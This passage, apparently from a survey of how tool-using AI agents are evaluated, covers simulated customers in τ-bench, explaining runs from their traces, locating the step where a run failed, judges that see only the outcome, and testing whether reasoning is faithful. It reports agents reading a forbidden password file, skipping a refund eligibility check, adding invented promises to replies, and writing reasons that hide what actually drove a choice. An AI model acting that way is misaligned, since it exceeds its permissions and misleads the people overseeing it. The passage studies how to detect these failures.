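where $V(t)$ is the benefit of supplying the information at time $t$, and $C(t)$ is the share of the actions so far that depended on it. The table gives the results for one set of tool-using tasks, as the chance that at least one of three attempts succeeds.

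| When the information arrived | Missing goal | Missing input data |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 0.80 | 0.57 |
| After 10% of the run | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| After 50% | 0.44 | 0.36 |
| After 90% | 0.39 | 0.25 |
| Never | 0.40 | 0.33 |

Correcting the goal barely helps by the end of a run, because nearly everything the agent did depended on it. Providing input data late even seemed to do harm, though some of these groups of tasks were small. Late information about restrictions still helped in a set of code repairs, where agents scored 0.68 when they learned the restrictions after 90% of the run and 0.56 when they never learned them. When the researchers let three models, all now old, ask questions freely, GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23% and Gemini 3 Flash in none. GPT-5.2's first question came 43% of the way through on average, which is too late to help much with a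 misunderstood goal.

A wrong result doesn't show where the error began. In the study by He and colleagues, the agent working alone almost always failed at both the currency exchange and the trip. In the currency task, the plan put two transactions into one step, and the agent carried out only one of them. The plan for the trip was fine, but the agent made an error when choosing an itinerary, so improving the plan would not have helped.

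A correct result can also hide a failure. In one task used by Huang and colleagues, an agent must set the access permissions for a directory. It can get every permission right and still fail because it opened a password file along the way that it was not allowed to read. *Explaining AI Agents Through Execution Traces* (Vineis, Veglianti and colleagues, 2026) cites research showing that tests that check only outcomes systematically miss a class of failures that the trace reveals.

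## Simulated users for testing assistants

Anyone who tests an assistant like the flight agent needs a customer for every run. Hiring people for thousands of conversations is slow and expensive, so developers usually have a second language model play the customer. This simulated user's mistakes and habits can change an assistant's score even when the assistant stays the same.

### A customer with a hidden goal

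In τ-bench, Yao and colleagues give the simulated user an instruction that the assistant never receives. One instruction from the retail tasks describes Mei Davis, who wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. If she can do only the return or the exchange, she will choose whichever saves more money, but she wants to know how much each would save. She is also in debt, sad and "very brief".

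The instruction includes a preference about money because every task must have exactly one correct outcome. Without it, two equally good conversations could leave the shop's database in different states, and a program could not determine which was right. Yao and colleagues tried each instruction with an assistant and rewrote it until they found no ambiguity.

At each turn, the model playing Mei receives the instruction and the conversation so far, but not the assistant's tool calls, and writes her next message. The run ends when the model outputs a stop marker or the assistant has taken 30 actions. As in the flight example, the assistant has to leave the database in the correct state and tell the customer the required facts, here the amounts 54.04 and 41.64. It scores 1 if it does both and 0 otherwise. It can score 1 even if it breaks a rule, for example by processing the return without asking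 Mei to confirm it.

Mei's wording changes from run to run, so the same task can succeed once and fail the next time. Yao and colleagues measure reliability with a score called pass^k, the chance that an assistant succeeds in all of $k$ attempts at a task. For a task with $c$ successes in $n$ runs, the estimate is

$$\binom{c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}$$

An assistant that succeeds in 6 of 8 runs has a 75% chance of succeeding in one attempt, but only a 21% chance of succeeding in all four of four attempts. GPT-4o completed about 61% of the retail tasks in single attempts, but its rate of succeeding in all eight of eight attempts (pass^8) was below 25%.

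The successor *τ²-Bench* adds phone troubleshooting, where the customer has to act as well as talk. The simulated user has its own tools, such as one that turns off aeroplane mode on a mock phone, and success depends on whether the phone works at the end. Success fell by 18 percentage points for GPT-4.1 and 25 for o4-mini when the assistant had to guide the customer instead of controlling the phone itself. *T1-Bench* (2026) uses the same two roles for tasks that span several service domains.

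### When the simulated user makes the mistake

Yao and colleagues read 40 failed retail runs and traced four to typos or ambiguities in the simulated customer's instruction, which they then corrected. A simulated customer can still make mistakes when its instruction is correct. For *τ²-Bench*, pairs of annotators read whole conversations in which GPT-4.1 played both customer and assistant, and they marked the customer's errors.

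| Tasks | Conversations with a customer error | Conversations where the error made the task impossible |
|---|---|---|
| Airline | 47% | 13% |
| Retail | 40% | 12% |
| Telephone support | 16% | 6% |

The score counts an impossible task as the assistant's failure, so at these rates a flawless assistant would complete only about 88% of the retail runs. If the errors were independent, it would succeed in all eight attempts 36% of the time ($0.88^8$), so the simulated customer may cause some of the unreliability that pass^k measures. The telephone tasks had fewer errors because the phone's software reports its own state, so the model has less to make up.

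In *UserProxyBench*, Jain and Sandhu (2026) used GPT-5.5 as the assistant throughout and changed only the model that simulated the customer. Across 375 tasks, the assistant's average score ranged from 0.644 with GPT-5.4-mini as the customer to 0.796 with Gemini 3.5 Flash. Two companies that tested the same assistant with different simulated users could therefore publish scores that differ by 0.15.

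Jain and Sandhu also scored the customers. Claude Opus 4.8 wrote four to eight criteria for each task from the customer's instructions and graded the conversations against them. In 24.4% of the successful runs, the customer broke at least one criterion. The most common fault was giving information too early. For example, one customer opened with a name and phone number, although the instructions required waiting until the assistant asked. In successful runs with such customers, the assistant made 1.06 fewer tool calls on average and asked 0.26 fewer questions.

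Early disclosure made the task easier, but the assistant's success rate was about 4 points lower on average when this happened, and the direction of the difference varied between models and types of task. Developers therefore can't detect this fault from the success rate. Claude also missed some faults. A simple program found 54 telephone runs in which the customer had skipped a required action, and Claude had passed the customer on every criterion in 23 of them.

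These criteria test whether a model follows its script. A customer could follow it perfectly and still behave unlike a person.

### Simulated and real customers on the same tasks

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, had 451 Americans play the customer in all 165 τ-bench tasks and compared their conversations with those of 31 simulated users. The assistant was always GPT-5.2. The table shows the results for GPT-4o, an older model that developers have often used to simulate users.

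| Share of the customer's messages | People | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Three words or fewer | 29.0% | 1.0% |
| Contain a polite expression | 15.3% | 49.0% |
| Express uncertainty | 7.3% | 14.6% |
| Propose a different approach | 8.4% | 19.1% |

When the assistant asked for a name, a postcode and, if possible, the order number, one person typed only "Daiki Johnson 80273". GPT-4o, playing the same customer, replied in full sentences and explained that it couldn't remember the order number. GPT-4o finished in three turns, while the person took eight. In another task, the assistant opened the wrong booking. The person pointed this out twice, but GPT-4o apologised and told the assistant to add bags to that booking.

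Newer models, including GPT-5.1, also differed from people. The best simulated user scored 76.0 on a scale from 0 to 100 that combines behaviour, task outcomes and ratings of the assistant. Separate groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with one another. The behavioural part of the score relies on matching words and phrases, so it can't be used to confirm that an angry message was a reaction to an error.

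GPT-5.2 completed 63.6% of the tasks with people and up to 77.8% with simulated users. Zhou and colleagues attribute the gap to simulated customers who volunteer all their information, tolerate mistakes and never lose patience. Their study doesn't separate these causes, and Jain and Sandhu's results suggest that early disclosure alone explains little of the gap.

Another possible cause is that people follow the task instructions less exactly than simulated customers do. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) read 45 failed conversations with simulated customers and 45 with real ones. They blamed the assistant alone for 49% of the failures with simulated customers and 24% of those with people, and the customer alone for 40% and 62%, respectively. A developer who studied only the simulated failures would work on the assistant's tool calls and overlook its trouble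 with confused or imprecise customers.

The participants in both studies were playing a role, and they may have tried less hard than customers whose own money is at stake. Zhou and colleagues also removed participants when a language model judged their role-playing to be poor, which may have made the sample more cooperative than real customers.

The study by Seshadri and colleagues shows that a simulated user can represent some people better than others. It tested GPT-4o as the assistant on 18 retail tasks, spread evenly over six levels of difficulty so that success with simulated users averaged 50%. With American participants, success averaged 45.2%. The rate was 50.6% for white speakers of Standard American English, close to the simulated average, but 39.4% for Black speakers of African American Vernacular English, about 11 points below it. Among participants aged 55 and over, the rates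 for these two groups were 52.1% and 33.4%, though the latter came from only 22 people. Among participants under 35, success rates in India, Kenya and Nigeria did not differ significantly from those in the United States.

Simulated users can also make a task look too hard. On tasks that had failed in all five simulated runs, real American users succeeded 30.8% of the time. Part of this gap comes from selecting tasks that failed every simulated run, since a task with a true success rate of 20% would fail all five about a third of the time.

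Real customers also disagree with the automatic score. In the study by Zhou and colleagues, customers judged 70.6% of the runs that scored 0 to be successful, and 33% of those that scored 1 to be failures or only partly successful. Some valid solutions score 0 because they leave the database in an unexpected state, and some customers may not notice a wrong booking. A language model can't simply replace customers' judgement, because GPT-5.1 rated the assistant much more favourably than people did, especially on how human it seemed.

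### Can prompts or other models make the customer realistic?

Zhou and colleagues tried to make GPT-5-mini a more realistic simulated user on 50 tasks by instructing it to reveal information gradually, vary its tone, push back and show frustration. Polite messages fell from 44% to 28%, closer to the human rate of 11%, but uncertain messages rose from 7% to 13%, further from the human rate of 6%. The combined score fell from 70.9 to 64.6. Seshadri and colleagues had more success with a narrower instruction to limit politeness, which reduced the error for some of the groups that the simulation represented worst.

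Kang (2026) argues in *User Simulation via Language Models* that developers should not use a fine-tuned assistant to play a user, because fine-tuning narrows the variety of a raw model's output. In Kang's tests on several collections of conversations, raw models predicted people's messages better than fine-tuned models did and produced more varied messages. But raw models are bad at following instructions, so Kang has a raw model write candidate messages and a fine-tuned model supervise the choice among them.

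When a test has one correct outcome, a simulated user has to do more than sound like a user. Zhou and colleagues tested four small models that their developers had fine-tuned to imitate users or human conversation, and none scored above 67.2. Assistants succeeded less often with these models than with people, probably because the models could not follow a complicated role. These results don't cover Kang's combination of two models, which might avoid the problem.

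### Whether the better assistant stays ahead

Developers often use these tests to choose between assistants. A simulated user that adds ten points to every score would do little harm there, because the order of the assistants would not change. Neither comparison shows whether simulated users rank assistants in the same order as people do, because people talked to only one assistant in each. Zhou and colleagues repeated part of their test with Gemini 3.1 Pro as the assistant, but this showed only that the ranking of the simulated users stayed largely the same.

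Assistants could easily rank differently with simulated users than with real ones. Suppose one assistant is good at drawing information out of customers and another is better at searching for flights. A simulated customer who volunteers everything removes the first assistant's advantage, so the second may rank higher in simulation than it would with real customers. Zhou and colleagues recommend comparing assistants broadly with simulated users, then having people repeat a smaller set of easy and hard tasks and reporting whether the ranking holds.

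### Predicting where people click

Companies also want simulated users to test websites. In a first-click test, participants look at a picture of a page and click where they would start a given task, such as activating a membership. For *What Would GPT Click*, Kuric, Demcak and Krajcovic (2026) obtained 12 such studies, covering 45 tasks and 3,431 participants, from organisations that had run them for their own purposes. Language models received the same pictures and questions, plus a list of clickable areas, because the models could not give accurate coordinates.

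In the main condition, GPT-4.1 received a description of the whole sample and predicted how many people would click each area. It correctly predicted the most-clicked area in 71% of tasks. Its predicted distribution of clicks differed significantly from the real one in 53% of tasks, and it spread clicks over an average of 5.4 areas per task, compared with 9.0 for people. It usually gave one area nearly all the clicks, often because that area's label shared words with the task.

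Describing the participants in detail did not significantly change the clicks. Simulating them one at a time made the results much worse. Nearly every simulated person clicked the same area, so the distribution of clicks differed from people's in 96% of tasks. GPT-5.2 with written reasoning spread its clicks over 6.5 areas on average, but it did not match people significantly better.

A team that relies on the model may approve a bad design. Real participants clicked misleading labels that the model did not click, and the test is meant to reveal those clicks. The model also reported problems that did not exist, such as slow loading in a still picture, which a team could waste time fixing. It picked the correct favourite in 71% of tasks, which might be enough for an early draft, but the team would have to ask people to find out which 29% were wrong.

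All three researchers are affiliated with UXtweak, which sells software for user research. They ran each condition once and tested only two models, both from OpenAI, so their warning that future models will probably share these faults goes beyond their evidence.

### Predicting the next action

Records of real shopping and browsing allow a longer test. Researchers can replay a person's session up to some step, have a model predict the next search, click or purchase, and count how often the prediction is right. Seshadri and colleagues cite a study by Lu and others which found that simulated users' intermediate steps differed substantially from those of people in real online shopping sessions.

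Like survey predictions, these scores need to be compared with a baseline, which here is a program that always predicts the most common next step. A wrong prediction may still be sensible, since a shopper comparing kettles could open any of five product pages next. Supplying the real history at every step also makes the test easier than a free simulation, in which one wrong click changes every page that follows.

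### Billions of personas

*MatrAIx* (Li, Hao and colleagues, 2026) offers simulated users on a much larger scale, with 8.3 billion personas, roughly one for every person alive, described by up to 1,290 attributes. Most come from a statistical model that draws attributes one at a time, so that education depends on age, and English proficiency depends on first language and region. The public release has about a million personas, of which 599,847 are derived from records of real people. More than half of those come from Wikipedia biographies, which do not represent ordinary customers well. To compensate, the researchers chose the other 400,000 so that the whole release roughly matches world figures for age, region, gender and urban residence.

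A company can have these personas answer surveys, talk to chatbots, browse websites or operate apps. The paper reports results from 18,189 runs on eight of the library's 1,010 tasks.

The paper's most prominent validation figure is a pass rate of 91.5%, or 366 of 400 runs. For each of ten traits, five personas had the trait and five had its opposite, and each persona completed a task in all four settings. A run passed if a language model judged that the agent had shown the trait or correctly suppressed it. An agent that ignored its persona and always behaved the same way would pass about half the time, so the personas clearly had an effect.

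This check does not measure whether agents behave like real people. If an agent with an impatient persona abandons a slow chatbot, the run passes, even if impatient people would have stayed. An agent could also pass while exaggerating the trait, as the simulated Europeans exaggerated theirs when their personas determined their answers too strongly. Li and colleagues write that companies still need human studies before they apply the results to real populations.

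Personas do not always produce useful differences. In one task, agents asked a chatbot for a meal plan and rated how likely they were to follow it. When GPT-5.5 played the users, none of the 82 attributes the researchers checked had a significant effect after correction for multiple comparisons, even though 66% of the parents whose children had left home gave the most common answer, compared with 46% of people changing careers.

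### Training against a simulated user

Developers also use simulated users to train assistants by reinforcement learning, as in *MUA-RL* (2025). The assistant attempts each task many times with a simulated customer, and training makes the steps in high-scoring runs more likely. People could hardly supply that many conversations. Jain and Sandhu estimate that 64 attempts at each of 1,000 tasks cost about $1,100 with the cheapest simulated user that followed its script in at least 84% of runs, and $3,600 with the most faithful one.

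Random errors by simulated customers probably do limited damage, although they sometimes lower an assistant's reward for correct steps. A consistent habit is more harmful because it biases every run in the same direction. If simulated customers always volunteer their booking number, an assistant that never asks for it gets the same reward as one that would have asked. The trained assistant may then guess or get stuck when a real customer types only "need to change flight".

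Nobody has shown how large this effect is. Jain and Sandhu measured how customers changed a finished assistant's conversations, but they did not train an assistant. They propose training one assistant against simulated users that follow their scripts well and another against users that follow them badly, then comparing the two. They would also have to test both assistants with real customers to find out which serves people better.

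## How a task agent is explained from the record of its run

Tests with simulated customers can show that an assistant fails four tasks in ten, but developers also need to know why. Most start with a run's trace, or stored log. A long trace can fill hundreds of pages, so researchers have built methods that label it, summarise it or pick out the step where the run went wrong.

### Scores for a single prediction

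Chaduvula and colleagues tried LIME and SHAP on a program that reads a job advertisement and predicts whether the job is in information technology. LIME makes many copies of the advertisement with some words deleted and runs the program on each. It then fits a weighted sum of the words to the results, and the weights are the explanation.

SHAP borrows a rule from game theory for sharing a payoff among players. It adds the words one at a time, in every possible order, and averages the change in the prediction when each word arrives:

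$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq F\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr]$$

Here $F$ is the set of all the words, $S$ is any group of them without word $i$, and $v(S)$ is the program's average prediction when it has only the words in $S$. Suppose only two words matter. The predicted probability of an IT job is 0.5 with neither word, 0.9 with "software", 0.2 with "accounting" and 0.7 with both. "Software" adds 0.4 if it comes first and 0.5 if it comes second, so its score is the average, 0.45. "Accounting" scores −0.25 by the same method. The two scores add up to 0.20, which is the change from 0.5 to 0.7.

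When Chaduvula and colleagues altered the advertisements slightly, the ranking of the words stayed fairly stable, with a correlation of 0.86 for a simple classifier and 0.61 for a small neural network. Stability does not show that an explanation is faithful, since a method can give the same wrong explanation every time.

SHAP could similarly help explain one step of the flight agent's run. It might show that the words "seats available" in the latest search result made the model more likely to book. But a customer who has paid too much will ask why the agent never looked up the fare. SHAP only scores the words in one prompt, so it can't show where in the run the agent should have looked it up.

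### Labels for whole runs

Chaduvula and colleagues therefore labelled complete runs. They used traces from 50 airline tasks in τ-bench and from 33 tasks in AssistantBench, where an agent looks for information on the web. A GPT-5 judge read each trace without knowing whether the run had succeeded. It decided whether the agent had broken any of six requirements:

- act in line with the user's goal
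- keep to a coherent plan
- choose suitable tools
- call the tools correctly
- keep track of the state of the task
- notice errors and recover from them

An agent breaks the fifth requirement if, for example, it goes on using a date that an earlier tool result has corrected. To find out which violations go with failure, the researchers divided each one's frequency in failed runs by its frequency in successful runs:

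$$\text{ratio}_r=\frac{a_r/A}{b_r/B}$$

where $a_r$ of the $A$ failed runs and $b_r$ of the $B$ successful runs violated requirement $r$. In the airline tasks, the agent lost track of the state in 52.6% of failed runs and 19.4% of successful ones, which makes the violation 2.7 times as common in failures. Runs with this violation succeeded 37.5% of the time, and the others 73.5%.

These figures come from very few runs, and the paper's counts are inconsistent. The percentages match 10 of 19 failures and 6 of 31 successes, but the paper's table lists 22 failures and 28 successes. If the judge had decided differently about two runs in each group, giving 8 of 19 and 8 of 31, the ratio would drop to 1.6. The researchers also compared six requirements, so chance probably inflated the largest ratio somewhat.

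The results for AssistantBench are weaker still, because only two of the 33 runs succeeded. The judge found a poor choice of tool in 48% of the failures and in neither success, which makes the ratio infinite. Even if successful runs had the same 48% rate, there would be about a 27% chance of the judge finding no poor choice of tool in either of the two.

A larger sample would still show only a correlation. A task with several bookings gives an agent more chances to lose track of the state, and more chances to fail for other reasons. In the airline runs, incorrect tool calls were more common in successes (45%) than in failures (32%). Chaduvula and colleagues suggest that these were minor mistakes that the agent could recover from.

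They used SHAP again at this level, training a simple model to predict success from the six labels and then scoring the labels with SHAP. Acting in line with the goal scored highest, followed by keeping track of the state and calling tools correctly. These scores reasonably summarize which labels the simple model relied on across 50 runs, but a developer can't use them to tell why a particular run failed.

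### A price limit the agent never checked

Vineis and colleagues explain individual runs by comparing what an agent treats as settled with the evidence in its trace. Suppose a customer wants a Friday morning flight to Seattle for less than $200. The agent searches for Friday flights to Seattle, and the search tool returns departure times but no fares. The agent then books the 8:10 flight.

The method first converts the log into a standard sequence of steps, keeping what the agent wrote separate from what its tools returned. A language model then splits the request into requirements that someone could check one by one. The four requirements here are Seattle, Friday, morning and under $200.

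At each step, the language model proposes three yes-or-no values for every requirement. Commitment is "yes" if the agent's next action treats the requirement as settled. Internal evidence is "yes" if the agent's own text supports it, including the details it enters into a tool. External evidence is "yes" if a tool's output supports it. Each "yes" needs a pointer to the place in the trace that justifies it, and an ordinary program discards any "yes" without a valid pointer. The three values determine one of eight labels.

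| Commitment | Internal evidence | External evidence | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Fully grounded |
| Yes | Yes | No | Self-grounded |
| Yes | No | Yes | Externally grounded |
| No | No | No | Genuine gap |
| Yes | No | No | Ungrounded |
| No | Yes | No | Missed internal evidence |
| No | No | Yes | Missed external evidence |
| No | Yes | Yes | Missed recognition |

The first four labels count as agreement between behaviour and evidence, and the last four count as mismatches. After the search, the agent's next action is to book, which commits it to all four requirements. Seattle and Friday are fully grounded, because the agent entered both in its search and the result confirmed them. The morning departure is externally grounded. The price requirement is ungrounded, because nothing in the trace supports it. It would still be ungrounded if the ticket turned out to cost $180,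 since the label depends on whether the agent had grounds for its action, not on the outcome.

The labels can also hide important differences. If the agent had written "fares on this route are usually about $150, so this one is under $200", the method could accept this unfounded guess as internal evidence and label the price self-grounded, which would remove the warning. If the search had returned a fare of $240, the method would still label the price ungrounded, because it records only whether evidence supports a requirement, not whether evidence contradicts it.

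Finally, a language model turns the completed report into a short narrative for the user. It receives only the report, so that it does not have to reconstruct the run from the raw log.

### How well these explanations match the trace

Vineis and colleagues tested the method on 548 traces of agents answering questions using tools such as web search and a calculator. They compared it with a direct approach, in which a model received the raw trace and wrote an explanation. Both approaches used Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a small, inexpensive model. The direct approach produced no explanation for 99 traces (18.1%), even after 20 attempts each, while the full method produced one for every trace. Some of the failures occurred because the trace was too long for the free Gemini plan the researchers used, so a model that accepted longer inputs would probably fail less often.

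To measure accuracy, the researchers had a human annotator build the same kind of report by hand for 32 traces, and calculated the share of the annotator's entries that the automatic report matched. The score was 0.90 for a *ReAct* agent, 0.84 for an agent that plans before it acts, and 0.64 for an agent whose traces came from an older public collection. The older traces contain mostly the agent's reasoning and no explicit calls to outside tools, which may explain the lower score. When the model filled in the whole report in a single call, the score was about 0.06.

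That last score may make the single-call reports look worse than they are, because one wrong value or pointer made an entire entry count as an error. The 32 traces also came from only 12 questions, and none involved an action like booking a flight.

People also gave a positive overall rating to 97% of the narratives from the full method and 31% of those written directly from the trace. They rated 73% of the direct narratives positively for completeness but judged 46% unfaithful to the trace. Readers without the trace could easily have trusted the unfaithful ones. When the model filled in the report in one call and the usual narrator worked from that report, 55% of the narratives got a positive overall rating. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from building and checking the report piece by piece.

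A language model was a poor substitute for the human raters. Of the direct narratives that both rated, the model gave 83% a positive overall rating, while people gave 22% a positive rating. The model did better when it compared narratives with the full method's report, finding 14 of the 16 that people had judged unfaithful to the trace.

### Finding the step that caused a failure

To repair an agent, developers need to know where a failed run first went wrong. In *TRAJDEBUG*, Qi, Yin and colleagues (2026) call an error decisive if the run would have succeeded had that one action been corrected, with everything before it unchanged and everything after it done properly. They call the earliest decisive error the critical step.

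The critical error in a failed run is hard to find because most of the run's mistakes did not cause the failure. In 50 failed runs, Qi and colleagues' annotators counted 381 mistakes, or nearly eight per run. The agent later repaired 62% of the mistakes other than the critical error, and another 7% had no consequences.

By convention, the earlier of two errors is blamed when correcting either could have prevented the failure. If the flight agent neither looked up the fare nor asked the customer to confirm it, correcting either omission could have prevented the purchase. The missing lookup is blamed because it came first, although a developer might find the missing confirmation easier to fix.

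Early attempts to automate the search did badly. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) studied failures in teams of agents. Its best method identified the responsible agent in 53.5% of cases but the exact step in only 14.2%. *TRAIL* (2025), the source of the older traces that Vineis and colleagues used, contains 148 traces in which experts marked 841 errors. The best model got both the location and type of error right only 18% of the time on question-answering tasks and 5% on programming tasks.

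Much of the problem seems to come from reading the whole trace at once. The system in *Holistic Evaluation and Failure Diagnosis of AI Agents* (2026) judges *TRAIL*'s traces one logged operation at a time, and it raised these scores to 62% and 64%. Newer models given the whole trace did no better than the original ones.

Qi and colleagues tested methods on longer and more realistic runs, 400 from the customer-service tasks of *τ²-Bench* and 86 from programming tasks. The table shows how often each method picked the exact step the annotators chose.

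| Method | Customer service (29 steps on average) | Programming (120 steps on average) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 41.5% | 10.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 45.3% | 17.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 52.5% | 17.4% |
| TrajDebug | 52.8% | 24.4% |

TrajDebug, their own system, looks for mistakes step by step and checks whether the agent repaired each one and whether it had a lasting effect. It then chooses the critical step from the mistakes that still matter. This method made almost no difference in customer service, and its lead in programming was six runs. At least two of three annotators agreed on the critical step in 98% of the customer-service runs and 92% of the programming runs, so the low scores are not simply the result of an impossible question.

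In *Fine-MFA*, Zhao, Gu and colleagues (2026) found that models were better at citing evidence than at finding the source of a failure. They collected 270 failed runs by agents that operated computer screens or acted in simulated physical environments. In one run, an agent filling in an expense claim misread a grade of B as an A at step 26. It therefore applied the full allowance instead of 80% at step 75 and entered too large an amount at step 83.

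GPT-5.6 Sol, which had tools to search the traces and view their images, scored 76 out of 100 for supporting its diagnoses with evidence but only 39 for locating the original error. Its accounts of how errors spread scored 85 for being supported by the trace, 15 for identifying the right events and 3 for connecting them correctly. A developer who checked only whether the trace supported each statement would accept many of these accounts. The model also helped grade some of the answers, which could have favoured it. The test did not include OpenAI's newer GPT-6 models.

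Even a correct and detailed diagnosis may not help an agent much. When Zhao and colleagues gave five models the correct location and type of each error, the models recovered from 30.9% of failures. Adding the evidence and the chain of consequences raised the recovery rate to 31.9%. The gain was larger, at 2.5 points, for failures that nobody could diagnose without the images.

### Planted errors and real ones

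Human annotation is slow, so some researchers create failures whose cause they already know. *Who&When Pro* is a collection of 12,326 such failures, made from successful runs. Its developers replayed each run up to some step, planted an error there and let the agent continue. According to *ReCast* (2026), they kept a run only if the error turned success into failure. This gives much better evidence of cause than a reader's opinion. *CoEvo-RSI* (2026) describes the task of finding the planted error as "nearly saturated" for runs with a single agent, meaning that systems already find almost all of the errors.

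However, high scores on planted errors can be misleading. In *Auditing Failure Attribution*, Xu and Gao (2026) trained a simple classifier that scores each step using only the words in that step. It found the planted error in all 311 runs of an agent that plays text games. GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 5 and o3, which read the whole run, found it in 56% to 59%. The classifier could not compare a step with earlier ones, so it must have detected the planted errors from their wording.

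In 310 of these runs, the agent's written reasoning also stopped right after the planted error, as a side effect of the procedure. Models that Xu and Gao fine-tuned on the runs scored almost 100%. When the researchers added ordinary reasoning to the later steps, the fine-tuned models' accuracy fell by 31 to 99 points, while GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 5 lost at most 9.

A second collection mixes 108 planted errors with 55 natural ones. Xu and Gao's simple classifier and GPT-4.1 tied on it overall, but for opposite reasons.

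| Errors found | Classifier that reads one turn at a time | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Planted | 65.7% | 48.1% |
| Natural | 20.0% | 54.5% |
| All | 50.3% | 50.3% |

A developer relying on the combined score would see no reason to prefer GPT-4.1, although it is far better at finding errors that agents make by themselves. Some of the difference may arise because the two kinds of error come partly from different types of task.

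### What a judge misses when it sees only the outcome

Companies often have a language model read the customer's request and the agent's final reply, then decide whether the agent handled the case well. *trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026) tested this at a simulated support desk where the agent must check that an order is eligible before refunding it. An agent that skips the check and refunds the right amount sends exactly the same reply as one that follows the rules, so a model that reads only the request and the reply cannot tell the two agents apart.

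The usual measure, the share of faulty runs that a judge flags, can conceal this problem. Mohammadi made 300 faulty runs, each by planting one fault in a copy of a correct run. Four of the six kinds of fault left the reply unchanged. A judge with 14 billion parameters, which saw only the request and the reply, still flagged between 34% and 76% of the runs with these faults, depending on the kind. It flagged the same runs just as often without the fault. Mohammadi therefore recommends a paired measure:

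$$\Delta = P(\text{flag}\mid\text{run with the fault})-P(\text{flag}\mid\text{same run without it})$$

For these four kinds of fault, $\Delta$ was zero. When the same model received every step and instructions to check each one, it flagged all 200 of these faulty runs and none of 100 correct ones. A smaller model with the same instructions caught 99% of the faults, but it was useless as a judge because it flagged 397 of the 400 runs in the test, correct or not.

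The judge could see every step of the run but did not always check the reply. In some runs, Mohammadi added an invented promise to the end of the reply, such as "I have also cancelled the subscription linked to this order", although the trace mentioned no subscription. The judge always caught one of the four invented sentences, but flagged the other three only once in 42 runs. In the runs it passed, it had checked the procedure and found it correct.

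Natural failures were also harder to catch than planted ones. When the 14-billion-parameter model handled 60 support-desk cases itself, a rule-based program found 13 faulty runs, and the step-checking judge caught 6 of them. In the other 7, the agent had looked up the order and then replied as if it had solved the problem. A larger model might catch these and check promises more carefully, but no model can tell from a reply that the agent skipped a check if the reply would be the same either way.

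Sometimes the task is at fault rather than the agent, because its instructions are unclear or a test is broken. *Verifying the Verifiers* presents AutoTriage, a judge that can run code and repeat tests in an isolated copy of the environment. People usually agree on whether the agent or the task was at fault. On a set of programming tasks, their agreement was 0.93, on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

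### What a log cannot show

Suppose the search had returned a fare of $180 and the flight agent had then booked the flight. Vineis and colleagues' method would label the price limit externally grounded. The label shows that the fare was in the prompt before the booking, but not that the model used it. The model might have booked the first flight on the list at any price. To find out, a developer has to change the fare in the stored search result and rerun the agent from that point.

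Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, argue that researchers need to rerun an agent with a changed history whenever they claim that something in that history caused its behaviour. Reading a finished trace cannot show whether something caused a failure or merely accompanied it. In the test, researchers restore the agent and its surroundings to their state in the middle of the run, change only the part of the history that the explanation names, and let the agent continue. They can repair an earlier error, insert a new one, replace the history with neutral text of the same length, or keep the words and attribute them to a different source.

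That last change can have a large effect. Pakhomov and Nijkamp cite an experiment by Chen and others, who moved identical false statements between a model's own earlier thoughts and messages from a user, a tool or a memory store. The rate at which models explicitly corrected the statements differed by 23 to 93 percentage points depending on where they appeared. A log would show that an agent left a wrong fare uncorrected, but not that it would have corrected the fare if it had appeared in a tool result.

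It is difficult to restore a run exactly from a point partway through. Pakhomov and Nijkamp tested this on 24 saved states in an environment where tools sometimes fail at random, using a fixed program in place of a language model. Copies restored from the same saved state always behaved alike, but they differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 cases when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 cases when tools failed 20% of the time. The saved states had left out the position in the sequence of random numbers that decided when a tool would fail. Once the researchers saved that too, every copy matched the original. The final scores were the same throughout, so comparing them would not have revealed the problem.

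A language model adds its own randomness, and exact replay may be impossible when a company hosts the model. One new run with a different fare therefore proves little, so the developer has to continue the run many times with each fare and compare how often the agent books. If it books in 19 of 20 runs at $180 and in 18 of 20 at $240, the fare probably had little influence on the decision, even though the log showed the agent finding a fare within the limit and then booking.

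## An agent's stated reasons and how they are tested

The flight agent's log may also contain a reason for the booking, such as "this fare is within the customer's limit, so I will book it". Researchers can test a stated reason like any other possible cause, by changing something and running the agent again.

### Before and after the action

Reasoning that an agent writes before acting can influence the action, because the model generates the action from text that includes the reasoning. If a customer asks the next day why the agent chose the 8:10 flight, the harness puts the log in a prompt and the model guesses a likely reason, much as another reader of the log would. That explanation cannot have influenced the choice, since it was written afterwards. The model that made the choice may still guess better than another reader, because it would probably make the same choice again.

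Reasoning that a model writes before its answer isn't necessarily faithful. A model may favour the 8:10 flight because it is at the top of the list, yet write that it chose the flight to arrive in time for lunch. One test is to alter the reasoning and see whether the answer changes. In 2023, Lanham and others did this with Claude models by cutting the reasoning short, inserting mistakes into it or paraphrasing it. If an answer stays the same despite a serious mistake in the middle of the reasoning, the model probably did not depend on that part. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that the effect varied a great deal from task to task.

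### Changing one input

Researchers use a different test to find influences that the reasoning leaves out. They run the model on a task, change one input and run it again. If the action changes, they check whether the written reasoning mentions that input.

Suppose the flight agent can choose between flights at 8:10 and 9:40, and in 20 runs it books the 8:10 flight 18 times. The researchers then add the words "partner airline" to the 9:40 flight and change nothing else. In 20 new runs, the agent books the 9:40 flight 14 times. The label clearly has an effect. But in 11 of those 14 runs, the reasoning mentions only the departure time and the seats, and it credits the label in the other 3. The usual score is

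$$F=\frac{\text{changed choices whose reasoning credits the new input}}{\text{all choices that changed to match it}}$$

which gives 3/14, or 21%. The score is approximate, because the agent chose the 9:40 flight twice even without the label, so about two of the 14 bookings would probably have happened anyway.

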